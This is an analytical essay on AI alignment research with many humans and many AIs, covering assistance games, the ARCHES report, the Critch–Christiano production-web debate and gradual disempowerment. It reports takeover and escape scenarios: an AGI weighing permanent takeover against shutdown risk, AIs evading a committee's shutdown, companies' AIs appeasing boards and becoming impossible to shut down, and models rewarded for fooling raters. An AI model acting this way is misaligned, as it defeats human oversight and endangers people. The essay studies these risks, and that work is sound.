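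Exaggeration can also make the group worse off. Suppose Ben's true value is 0.4. With honest reports, the robot makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 81 to Ann and 36 to Ben, or 117 in total. If Ann reports 1.0 and Ben reports 0.0, it makes the mixed batch, which is worth only 100 in total. The human in the original game also didn't make what she liked best, but she did this to help the robot understand her preferences. She had no reason to deceive the robot, since doing so would have harmed only her.

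Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Russell, study the general problem of a robot assisting several humans in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020). They say that the one-human setting appeals to researchers because the human and the robot share a goal, but that it doesn't fit real AI systems such as recommendation systems, self-driving cars and the algorithms used in parole decisions. So existing AI systems, rather than a new forecast about superintelligence, led them to add more humans.

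With more than one person, a further question is whether the robot can follow a rule under which each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. If the robot adds up the values people report, they don't always have one. Suppose Cara values paperclips and staples equally, so she wants the mixed batch. If the other person reports 0.9, Cara can get it by reporting 0.1, but if the other person reports 0.1, she has to report 0.9. Her best report depends on what she thinks the other person will report.

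Fickinger and colleagues apply a voting theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. When people care much less about their demonstrations than about what the robot does afterwards, the only non-random rules that pass the test either limit the robot to two possible outcomes or let a single person decide. If the robot may choose partly at random, only mixtures of similarly restricted rules pass.

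The theorem applies when people might rank the outcomes in any order, and the paperclip game is easier because nobody ranks the mixed batch last. The robot could ask Ann and Ben for their favourite batch, make it if they agreed, and make 50 of each if they didn't. Neither could then gain by lying, but the robot would no longer always maximise their total value, because it would make the mixed batch whether Ben's value was 0.2 or 0.4. Fickinger and colleagues prove a more general version of this. The robot only has to watch and copy a single human who always chooses her favourite option, but when there are several humans, knowing everybody's favourite may not be enough to find the best option for the group.

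They also tested a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm on a small grid, where two simulated people each demonstrated a route and the algorithm inferred one reward from both. The second person did best by demonstrating her own favourite route when the two people's preferences overlapped, but when their preferences conflicted, she could do better with a different route that shifted the inferred reward towards what she wanted.

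People have less reason to lie about their preferences if lying lowers their own reward. Fickinger and colleagues consider people who take turns choosing an option and receive its reward while the robot watches. Anyone who pretends to prefer a different option gets that option's smaller reward for the turn. The more turns people take before the robot makes its final choice, the less they can gain by pretending, and in the limit they have no reason to lie. Even in a simple vote with three people and three options, having people demonstrate their preferences instead of announcing them removes the opportunity to manipulate the result in one ninth of all cases.

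This is only a partial remedy. A very capable AI would probably do far more for people than they could do for themselves while teaching it, just as the robot makes 90 staples after watching someone make two. People would then lose little by lying to the AI compared with what they could gain.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent research on assistance games has often kept the two players and worked on making the game easier to solve. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps someone construct a house in a version of Minecraft. Only the human can see the plan for the house. Earlier assistance games mostly had around ten possible goals or fewer, while this one has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The assistant learns to predict the plan and the human's next moves, then searches through possible sequences of actions, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess.

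With a simulated human, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a participant removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the others.

Laidlaw and colleagues present the assistance game as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which can reward a model for fooling the people who rate its answers and gives it little reason to ask them what they mean. An assistant for one user is the natural setting for that comparison. Their paper mentions superintelligence only in its closing impact statement, which cites Russell's argument that assistance games could help control it.

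Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a human and an assistant who play many rounds while the human's preferences change. The two have the same reward, but they start without a common language and must learn what each other's actions mean. The paper, which Russell co-wrote, gives the first efficient methods with a proven guarantee. Over enough rounds, the pair earn at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have. No efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues justify the model as a description of how people and assistants interact. Their result also suggests a practical reason for leaving out a second human, since cooperation is already hard between one human and one assistant who have no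 motive to lie to each other.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) look for assistance games that a robot can solve quickly while working with someone. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and each has one more to place. One possible shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants the first shape, but the robot initially gives it a probability of only 20 per cent.

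If she puts her block at the side, a robot that expects her to act as if she were alone raises its estimate for the shape she wants to at most 33 per cent, because that move fits both shapes. It then puts its own block on top and completes the wrong one. If she puts her block on top instead, it is too late. After the same side move, a robot that expects her to teach it infers that she would have used the top if she had wanted the second shape, so it places its block correctly. Lazarski and Fisac call this robot corrigible, meaning that the human can correct it whatever it believed at the start. They use two players for reasons of robotics and computational difficulty, and do not forecast how many powerful AIs there will be.

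A model outside this line of research comes closer to assuming a single winner. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers one AGI facing a "unified human authority" that may shut it down. At each step the AGI can keep cooperating, with some risk of shutdown, or take control permanently at a one-time loss of reward. If the risk is 1 per cent per step and the AGI values each future step 1 per cent less than the one before, it gains by taking control whenever that loss is less than about 49 steps' worth of reward.

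The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so the AGI has something like a decisive strategic advantage from the start. Saklakov makes this assumption to keep the analysis simple and gives no argument that one AI project will get far ahead of the others. The paper describes one AGI and one human authority as the simplest case and leaves formal analysis of larger groups to future work. Saklakov does conjecture that if there were several AGIs, one with nothing to lose by fighting could be enough to start a wider conflict.

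## The ARCHES report and its case for studying many humans and many AIs

Researchers who study one human and one robot usually leave larger groups for later. Critch and Krueger tried to get those groups studied sooner with ARCHES, their 2020 report of more than a hundred pages on how technical research could make AI less likely to cause human extinction. ARCHES seems to be the first large attempt to sort safety research by how many humans and AI systems it involves.

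Critch began using the four combinations in 2018, in a course on AGI safety at Berkeley, because his students kept switching between them without saying so. He explains this in *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview that goes further than the report on several points.

ARCHES is mainly about *prepotent* AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop even if they all agreed to. It need not be superintelligent, just as a virus can kill a person without being clever, and it need not be the work of one developer. In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, a company's AI runs a system for developing machine learning but lacks some crucial ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that provides that ability. The AI finds the algorithm and becomes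 unstoppable, though neither group built an unstoppable AI on its own.

### Delegation instead of alignment

Critch and Krueger organise their report around *delegation*, in which people hand responsibility for a task to one or more AI systems. They compare it to a chief executive, Alice, handing work to an employee, Bob. Alice has to understand what Bob can do (comprehension), explain what she wants (instruction), and be able to cancel his access to the building if he starts behaving erratically (control).

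ARCHES avoids the word "alignment" because its meaning becomes less clear as more people and AIs are involved. If three AIs work for different people, "aligned" could mean that each serves its own user or that the three together do something good. It is even less clear what it means for one AI to be aligned with people who disagree. In the interview, Critch says that some people would accept a 1 per cent chance of dying to double their lifespan, while others would refuse.

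The new word lets researchers ask whether a committee understands its AI, or can switch it off, before anyone has settled whose wishes should win. The report also avoids that question when it counts a prepotent AI as misaligned only if humanity could not survive it, since nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction. This is a very low standard, because an AI that kept everyone alive under a permanent dictatorship would meet it. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he disliked the value judgment in this definition and would have preferred to call such systems "unsurvivable".

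### How one AI becomes many

According to Critch and Krueger's *multiplicity thesis*, a world with one powerful AI serving one person would not last long. Soon after someone learned to delegate effectively to such a system, other people would have reasons to seek a share of control, and its owners or their rivals would have reasons to build more like it. The report describes four ways this could happen, and events since 2020 provide some evidence on each.

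Outsiders may demand a say because the system is so powerful, as investors and governments have done. Microsoft put billions of dollars into OpenAI, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. But these outsiders mostly influence the company rather than instruct its models directly, so the AI may still receive a single set of instructions.

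The creators may also quarrel, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never discussed what to do next. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and in 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Critch and Krueger expected such quarrels to leave one AI with several principals, but the founding of Anthropic instead added another developer with its own AIs.

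Selling copies is an obvious way to make money from a powerful system. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, within weeks of the report's publication. That September, Critch imagined Microsoft paying OpenAI to summarise thousands of emails from customers, an arrangement in which nobody would be responsible for the whole result. However, companies have mostly sold access to their models rather than copies. A developer that sells only access can change or withdraw a model for all its customers at once, so control has spread much less than use. Companies that publish their models' parameters, as Meta and several Chinese developers have done, give up that control.

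AI companies have quickly reproduced their rivals' successes. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring both Google and Anthropic had their own chatbots. The best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly tied in November 2026, which suggests that the leaders have not become much harder to catch.

The multiplicity thesis has therefore held up so far, but none of the AI systems released since 2020 could have stopped other people from building more. The owner of a system with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to sell it and disable its competitors. Critch said in the interview that some people respond to the thesis by wanting to make the first system powerful enough to prevent any others. He accepted the logic but called the plan politically and socially "crazy". A team large enough to win the race would probably include people who objected to taking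 over the world, and outsiders would resist too. This is a good argument about a large company of human researchers, but it is less convincing if AIs do most of the research, because fewer people would then be in a position to object.

### Whether to prepare early

Researchers who expect many AIs could still wait to study them until they exist, much as Hanson recommended. Critch and Krueger consider an optimistic case for waiting, in which people use ordinary politics to manage a technology that each of them can already control. For example, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to ban CFCs in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. The engineers who maintain the internet's basic protocols also reach agreement without a formal hierarchy.

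Countries can cooperate without a mathematical theory of cooperation, as the optimists say, but 14 years is a long time in AI. Fourteen years before 2026, researchers were excited that a neural network could recognise objects in photographs. The protocol also covered a small group of chemicals that manufacturers could replace, while AI is useful for almost everything.

To support the pessimistic view, ARCHES again cites the flash crash of 2010 and adds the First World War, when generals had not adapted their tactics to machine guns and mustard gas. It also considers what would happen if half of all humans could suddenly think a thousand times as fast. Science and diplomacy might improve enormously, but people might also pollute the planet or try to seize power faster than anyone could respond.

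The crash supports the pessimists' main point that a system can fail even if each part does roughly what its owner wants. It also shows that people can recover from such failures. Share prices regained most of their losses the same day, and regulators later introduced new rules for halting trading. Critch and Krueger reply that people would have no chance to learn from a failure that caused human extinction.

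ARCHES declines to predict which view will prove correct and argues for precaution. It holds that pessimism is most useful when it leads people to prevent what they fear, so researchers should work on multi/multi problems before society needs the solutions. The report presents this as a value judgment. The argument has the advantage of requiring only a reasonable chance of trouble, not a confident forecast, but it leaves open how much effort researchers should move away from single systems.

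ARCHES gives a stronger reason for urgency by separating the benefits of research from those of deployment. Learning how one AI can serve one person helps researchers understand larger groups of people and AIs. But if a breakthrough made AIs reliably obedient, companies could sell them immediately, and AIs with different owners would interact before anyone had studied the consequences. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that alignment researchers had made the same complaint about people who made AI more capable without working out how to align it.

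### The 29 research directions

Critch and Krueger describe 29 directions for research, which fall into their four categories as follows.

| Category | Directions | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 12 | Handing control back to a person safely |
| Single/multi | 8 | Supervising a hierarchy of AIs |
| Multi/single | 5 | Giving a committee privacy from its own AI |
| Multi/multi | 4 | Finding stable arrangements that humans survive |

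Even in ARCHES, single/single research gets the most directions, partly because a direction that is useful in several categories appears only under the simplest one. ARCHES also states that it does not rank the directions by importance.

A plane's autopilot should not switch itself off until the pilot has taken over. The general problem for one human and one AI is to design systems that always stop in a state from which a person can safely carry on.

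With one human and many AIs, the person no longer has time to supervise each one. In "hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning", an AI that lacks information can ask a person or another AI in the hierarchy. Researchers have to work out which questions should reach the person, and how to stop the AIs from exploiting mistakes in their supervisors' judgment. Switching the AIs off also becomes more complicated, because losing all of them at once could be much more disruptive than losing one, just as a hospital can cope if one doctor takes the day off but not if they all do.

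If a committee in charge of one AI suspects that the AI is misaligned, its members need to discuss this without the AI finding out and acting to avoid a shutdown. Another of the multi/single directions is to teach an AI to model how a committee deliberates, so that it can serve the committee better. But an AI that was very good at this might guess what the members would say in private, which would defeat the purpose of excluding it.

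In the multi/multi example, an equilibrium among humans and AIs could be stable, in that no player could gain by changing strategy alone, and still end with the humans dead or replaced. Critch and Krueger want to find equilibria that guarantee the humans' survival. One possible safeguard is limiting the AIs' computing power so that people keep enough control. Researchers could not set that limit by testing AIs one at a time, because it depends on what the AIs can do together.

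### Why earlier researchers started with one of each

The report also reviews five earlier research agendas: Soares and Fallenstein's agenda for MIRI, the institute's later agenda on machine learning, a 2015 paper by Stuart Russell and colleagues on research priorities, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), and a 2018 proposal, which Krueger helped to write, for aligning agents by learning a reward from people.

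In the interview, Critch suggested reading *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* while pretending that existential risk is ridiculous. *Concrete Problems* still makes sense as a paper about robots that might knock over vases. He thought much of Soares and Fallenstein's agenda could also be about domestic robots or Netflix recommendations, and he saw this as a strength. Work that makes sense without any risk of extinction also makes sense without a forecast that one AI will take over the world. But the researchers may not have said what they expected. Critch recalled that people worried about extinction used "AI safety" as a euphemism in those years, because it was hard to discuss bad outcomes at all.

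Critch and Krueger suggest that researchers focused on single/single problems because these were simpler but still hard. They do not attribute the focus to an expectation that one AI would win. The omission matters because they were criticising the focus, and tracing it to a mistaken forecast would have helped their case.

Critch came closer to saying so in the interview. He imagined a researcher who thinks, "The world's broken. I want to fix it", and decides to build one AI powerful enough to do it. That researcher would naturally study how to make one AI obey one person. Critch had been a research fellow at MIRI and said he knew many people who wanted a powerful machine to take control and protect humanity, so his account deserves some weight. But it describes a plan more than a forecast, and someone could plan to build a single world-saving AI because they expected many competing AIs and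 thought the competition would be fatal.

Critch also gave a reason for single/single work that doesn't depend on expecting a single winner. Many researchers see it as the study of what multi/multi systems will be made of, just as people planning to build a house need to know whether clay or wood is the better material. Critch considered this reasonable, though he thought multi/multi work was more urgent.

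Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, traces the word "alignment" to a 2002 conference paper by Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter on aligning an agent's values with its user's. As far as he knew, existential risk was not their motive. This shows that people could arrive at the one-human, one-AI problem without expecting a single superintelligence. It doesn't show that later researchers got the problem from them, since Critch found no citations of their paper in later alignment work inspired by existential risk.

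### Critch's ranking of research areas

ARCHES avoids saying which research matters most, but Critch's November 2020 essay gives ten existing research areas scores out of 10. "Helpfulness" is how much he expected new contributions to reduce existential risk, given how people would probably use them. "Neglect" is how far technical progress fell short of what he thought the world needed. The label "zero" means that the simplest version of the problem has no human in it.

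| Research area | Simplest case | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coping with unfamiliar conditions | zero/single | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Theory of agents | zero/single | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Training several AIs together | zero/multi | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Learning people's preferences | single/single | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoiding side effects | single/single | 4 | 5 | 4 |
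| Human-robot interaction | single/single | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Making AI's reasoning understandable | single/single | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | multi/single | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Algorithms for group decisions | multi/single | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | multi/multi | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch called the scores entirely subjective, but they show that he wasn't simply asking for more research on groups of AIs. The three areas with several humans average 7 for helpfulness, while the four with one human average 4.75. The number of AIs makes little difference, since the two areas with several AIs average 5 and the eight with one average 4.5. Training several AIs together scores only 2, because Critch expected companies to use the results to run fleets of fast-moving machines. Better cooperation between AIs could also help them exclude humans.

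Learning people's preferences scores only 1 for helpfulness because Critch expected companies to use the results mainly to model consumers in order to make more appealing products and advertisements. He also thought that progress would speed up the release of powerful AI and leave less time to agree on international treaties. The area's scores for neglect are low because the advertising industry has always depended on this research. Developers routinely use human feedback to train chatbots, which suggests he was right that the area would get plenty of attention.

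Accountability scores highly because it could help governments regulate AI companies. Critch argued that companies can more easily dismiss a proposed rule as impossible when the necessary technique is ten years away than when it is one year away. Researchers can therefore make a rule politically realistic by starting work on the technique before anyone demands it. He contrasted AI companies, which could develop almost any algorithm in private, with drug companies, which need certification and outside audits to work with dangerous viruses.

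The ranking rests on a forecast that there will be many AIs with many owners, which Critch states more openly than ARCHES does and which clearly shaped what he wanted people to study. He expected companies that learned to align powerful AIs with individual users to sell this ability widely, because sales would bring in money and information, while keeping it to themselves would look antisocial and annoy politicians. He admitted that he might be wrong and welcomed research on the case where one group keeps the ability to itself, but that was "not where most of my chips lie".

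In the comments, Paul Christiano questioned one of the lowest scores. Critch thought that making AI more reliable would mostly lead companies to release it sooner. Christiano suggested that a company might release a system once its reliability and speed together were good enough, in which case research on reliability would make the released systems more reliable and somewhat slower. Critch replied that reliability matters so much to companies that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct, so better research would mainly bring the release date forward.

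## The dispute over whether aligning each AI is enough

Critch's ranking implied that getting every AI to do what its own user wants would leave much of the danger in place. Paul Christiano thought it would remove most of the danger in the scenarios Critch went on to describe. He had published a widely used definition of this goal in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), two years before Critch's ranking. It says an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this property by the more specific name *intent alignment*.

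### What Christiano's definition leaves out

An AI can meet this definition and still make mistakes. If an assistant buys apples because it believes its employer likes apples, Christiano counts it as aligned even if the employer prefers oranges. He would also count an assistant as aligned if it fails to foresee a side effect, or if it tries to build another aligned AI but builds a misaligned one. Under this definition, learning more about the world would make an assistant better at its job without making it more aligned.

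He also leaves out the problem of working out what is right. He accepts that a broader definition would be defensible, but thinks it would include problems that are much less urgent and probably need completely different techniques. He admits that even the narrow definition is imprecise, because it is unclear what a machine-learning system is "trying" to do. Its training objective doesn't determine this. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but most of what people do isn't motivated by that goal.

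None of these reasons depends on a single AI winning, and Christiano published them in the same year as his case for a slow takeoff.

Christiano at first called his subject "the AI control problem", following Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He changed the name in 2017 after an email discussion with people from MIRI, in which someone suggested using "alignment" for what Bostrom calls the second principal-agent problem. Bostrom's first is between the people who pay for an AI project and the people they hire, and his second is between the project and the AI it builds. Christiano therefore took his problem partly from a book that argued for a single winner, and that forecast may have helped make the problem famous. But every project has this problem with its own AI, however many projects there are.

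The definition mentions only the operator. On AXRP, Christiano's example of misalignment was an AI that wants paperclips while "humanity" wants to flourish. One operator can represent everybody here, because nobody wants a world full of paperclips. The example doesn't address what happens when operators want different things.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch tried to show how such a world could end badly. In his main story, competing companies sell software that can run a business. Managers can hand over nearly all their work to it, and firms that refuse fall behind. The most automated firms negotiate faster than people can, and those in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another and with robot manufacturers. Together they can soon make almost anything without outside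 help. Critch calls this group the *production web*. One member develops software that also does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced nearly all the workers, who leave with generous payments.

At first people benefit greatly from this. Goods are so cheap that nobody can prove in court that the companies are harming consumers. But the companies stop using banks, which are too slow, and regulators lose the records they would need for an audit. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the factories, which are also too well defended to shut down. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

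Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, the banks automate too, and countries with strict regulations have to relax them or their economies fall behind. He calls this kind of development a *robust agent-agnostic process*, robust because it continues when one participant drops out, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't depend on who carries out which step.

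A group of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere. Similarly, shutting down or realigning one company in the production web would achieve little if competition led another to replace it. Critch thinks people should make AIs that strongly prefer not to harm humans and also reduce the competitive pressure on companies. He calls both remedies valuable and "arguably necessary".

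The story relies on the assumption that companies nearly always adopt whatever is most efficient. One reader pointed out that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may object to the changes. These points make the process slower and less certain, but they don't explain what would stop it.

### What would an aligned chief executive do?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, replied that the production web looked like ordinary misalignment, because the management programs weren't pursuing their owners' goals. Christiano developed the same objection, arguing that an aligned company would also automate, trade and grow as fast as it could, but for its shareholders, and would give them its resources when they asked. He wanted Critch to name a decision by which an aligned AI chief executive helps to cause the disaster. He asked why, if oxygen was running out, the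 AI wouldn't work as hard to secure it as other AIs worked to secure electricity, and why it wouldn't tell the board what was happening.

Critch answered with a story about the board, whose AI follows instructions at every step. At first the directors meet their AI regularly and correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so they tell it to carry on without them. It warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Each board wishes the others would slow down too, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch points to antitrust law as one obstacle.

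He also objected to treating alignment as something an AI either has or lacks. An AI with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error in each decision would almost certainly make at least one over a million decisions. These errors are fatal only if they are irreversible or build up uncorrected, which is more likely once the board has stopped checking.

Christiano was willing to discuss degrees of alignment but denied that this AI was highly aligned. In his view, an AI that keeps its board content from day to day while taking the company steadily further from what the board really wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

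By Christiano's own 2018 definition, whether the AI is aligned depends on what it knows. If it can see that its actions will kill the shareholders and continues anyway, it isn't trying to do what they want. If it is mistaken about where the competition is heading, it resembles the assistant who bought apples, and the disaster happens despite intent alignment. Critch's story could be read either way. Another reader suggested that the two men might be imagining different kinds of check. If a few people could correct the AI in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned. If correcting it would take a large part of the effort that went into training it, Christiano's description fits better.

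Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how much companies would lose by spending on human welfare. Critch feared that companies with no aim except acquiring more resources would outcompete those that spent some of theirs on people. Christiano thought this would happen extremely slowly. He estimated that if everyone else saves 99 per cent of their income and you save 95 per cent, your share of the economy will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the loss is nearer a third, which strengthens his point. Your wealth would still have grown almost 7,000-fold.

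Critch replied that the parts of rival societies devoted to production might cooperate with one another better than the societies themselves did, and eventually overwhelm those societies. Christiano couldn't see why they would cooperate so well. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose money and be less likely to survive than one that charged for them. Critch never gave a concrete example that satisfied Christiano, and this claim is probably the weakest part of the production web scenario.

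### Two perfectly loyal AIs

Christiano did agree that an aligned AI isn't automatically good at bargaining. An example shows how loyal AIs can produce a result none of their owners wants. Suppose two companies each have an AI that serves its owner perfectly. Each AI can hold back or expand as fast as possible, and neither knows what the other will choose. Each cell gives the first owner's payoff, then the second owner's.

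| | Second AI holds back | Second AI expands |
|---|---|---|
| First AI holds back | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| First AI expands | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

If the second AI holds back, the first gets its owner 70 by expanding or 50 by holding back. If the second expands, the first gets its owner 30 by expanding or 10 by holding back. Expanding is better by 20 in both cases, and the second AI faces the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both AIs expand and each owner receives 30, though each would have received 50 if both AIs had held back. Making the AIs more loyal wouldn't help, because neither has disobeyed or misunderstood anyone.

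If an enforceable agreement makes an AI's owner pay a fine of more than 20 for expanding, holding back is better whatever the other AI does. But somebody has to detect the expansion and collect the fine. If inspectors catch only one offender in four, the fine has to exceed 80, which is more than the 70 an owner can make by expanding alone.

Repeated dealings can work without an inspector. Suppose each AI holds back until the other expands, and from then on always expands. An AI that breaks the truce gains 20 once and loses 20 in every later round. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, the truce holds when

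20 ≤ 20δ + 20δ² + 20δ³ + …

The right-hand side equals 20δ/(1 − δ), so δ must be at least 1/2. If an AI needs two rounds to notice that its rival has expanded, δ must be at least about 0.71. The truce also depends on later rounds, because an AI that could use its first gain to disable its rival would face no retaliation.

With verifiable commitments, the AIs can cooperate even if they meet only once. Each shows the other that it will hold back if and only if the other does, much as FairBot cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will. An AI that switches to expanding then gets its owner 30 instead of 50, because the other AI expands too. This works only if each side has good evidence that the program it has inspected controls the other company, and that the owner can't override it or run a second AI in secret.

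The AIs would still have to agree on terms. If the owners can pay each other, they have 100 to divide, and each is better off with any share above the 30 they would get without a deal. A loyal AI might demand 65 for its owner. If both do, their demands add up to 130, the talks fail and each owner gets 30.

### Whether the AIs could solve it themselves

Kosoy thought that people with aligned AIs could ask them to design cooperative ones. She added that AIs would have a reason to make themselves cooperative if there was even a small chance that others would do the same. The example supports her, provided the AIs can verify each other's commitments. An AI that offers to hold back if its rival promises the same loses nothing if the rival refuses, because it can still expand and get its owner 30. If the rival accepts, its owner gets 50. Kosoy concluded that solving alignment for one AI and one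 user might plausibly solve cooperation too, though she wanted more research.

She thought a world with many AIs raised some new technical problems. Aligned AIs might have to compete with misaligned ones, so making an AI safe must not make it much less capable. She suspected that nobody could fully achieve this, and that aligned AIs would need a substantial head start.

Carl Shulman, who had debated Hanson in 2008, also thought that good advice from aligned AIs would prevent most of Critch's disasters. He pointed out that a handful of governments can regulate a large share of the world's economy and an even larger share of its AI and computing industries. If AIs truthfully told these governments' leaders that competition was about to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves, they would have every reason to stop it. He compared this to avoiding nuclear war, where leaders are protecting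 their own lives, rather than to climate policy, where they have to make sacrifices for other people.

Suppose that in the two-company example, everybody dies and both owners get 0 if both AIs expand. An AI that expects its rival to expand does better by holding back, because its owner then gets 10 instead of 0. Expanding is no longer the best choice in every case, and both owners badly want a deal. But this reasoning assumes that one AI's restraint is enough to prevent the disaster. With hundreds of companies using up the oxygen, one that held back would lose business and its owner would suffocate anyway. Shulman's optimism therefore depends on a few powers being able to control everyone else, and he acknowledged that the situation could change if AI allowed small firms and countries to match them.

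An aligned AI's good advice could also come too late to prevent a war. Critch described a war in which two countries let automated systems retaliate against any apparent attack, and one system malfunctions. Another participant in the discussion imagined a version in which the AIs are loyal but worse at military strategy than their governments believe. The AIs recommend threatening automatic retaliation in good faith, and once fighting begins, it moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman replied that an AI trusted with nuclear weapons should be able to forecast the risk. The other participant thought leaders might trust the AI because it was better than people at other things, and that competition would discourage them from testing it properly.

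*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a 2024 essay, is pessimistic for a related reason. It imagines a growing number of people with obedient AIs that can improve themselves. Any of these people could order an AI to hide, grow stronger and attack, and whoever attacks first probably wins. The players face this prisoner's dilemma only once, so the threat of later retaliation can't keep the peace. The essay compares the situation to the nuclear standoff, which has lasted without disaster but has so far involved only nine countries. A reader objected that all the participants would have superhuman advice, and that the AIs would warn them if treating the situation as winner-take-all was likely to end in disaster. This might deter most of the participants, but in the essay's scenario one vicious person who ignores the warning is enough to cause a disaster.

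### Which research companies will pay for anyway

Critch based his advice to new researchers less on alignment's importance than on who else would work on it. Technology companies want products that follow instructions, so he expected them to spend heavily on alignment. He saw much less reason for them to study how rival companies or countries could reach agreements. He thought an extra researcher would achieve more on that problem, though he wasn't asking Christiano to change fields.

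Christiano thought companies might stop working on alignment too early. Customers and boards could be satisfied with an AI that appeared to do a good job and passed every audit, even if it was misaligned in ways they couldn't see. Few people were working on alignment in 2021, and a small field can't expand quickly when it is suddenly needed. He supported work on cooperation too, but expected research on how existing people and institutions cooperate to be more useful than training several AIs together. Shulman added that aligned AIs could do the technical work on cooperation once they were clever enough, and that the more important agreements were those made between humans while AI was still being developed.

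Both predictions about companies look partly right. AI developers have put much effort into making models follow instructions, but by 2026 they still could not make them do so reliably. They have also begun to study groups of AIs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that coordination doesn't naturally emerge from greater intelligence or from aligning individual systems. But a company has an obvious commercial reason to make its own agents work well together, and a much weaker one to pay for research that would help it make binding agreements with its competitors.

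The exchange suggests that a forecast of many AIs does not necessarily lead to research on many AIs. Critch's forecast fitted his priorities. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that rival societies would gradually give up control of their AI until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3 per cent chance that a single power would take over the world. Shulman also took seriously the possibility of a robot rebellion involving AIs from several companies or countries, but still thought that aligning individual AIs would remove most of the risk. Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on alignment research, thought the production web required failures of both alignment and coordination, so fixing either would make it implausible. He leaned towards alignment as the better target for technical work, but thought a researcher's own interests mattered more to the choice.

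### Losing control without a takeover

The dispute resumed in 2025 when Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, a more detailed account of how people might lose control of economies and governments. The paper argues that AIs could permanently deprive humanity of power without plotting to seize it. Krueger, Critch's co-author on ARCHES, also co-wrote it.

Their argument begins with why economies and states serve people at all. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because companies need staff and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AIs do the work, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what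 its citizens think.

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to make losses elsewhere worse. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, and then replace more people. Young people may stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which gives employers another reason to buy machines. In the milder outcome, humans stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford food.

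The group says that aligning individual AIs with their designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing this outcome. They call for research on measuring people's loss of influence and on how huge numbers of AIs and institutions interact. They also say that fears of misuse and sudden takeover have motivated most work on existential risk from AI. This comes close to blaming the expectation of a single winning AI for the choice of research, but they are criticising the expectation of sudden change, and several AIs could also take over suddenly.

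*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people could still have income from capital, which humans will own by default. Loyal AIs could invest it for them, as Bostrom had pointed out, and governments could tax whatever AIs earned for themselves. The likely result is that a few people become extremely powerful, which the piece agrees is dangerous. But it's hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose power as well. They would have truthful advisers, are few enough to negotiate, and would deal with one another repeatedly. The piece guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

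This is a good answer to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it offers little reassurance to people who own no capital, since every important AI could be perfectly aligned with somebody else. Aligning each AI with one human is enough to protect humanity in general only if most humans have an AI, or a government, that represents them.

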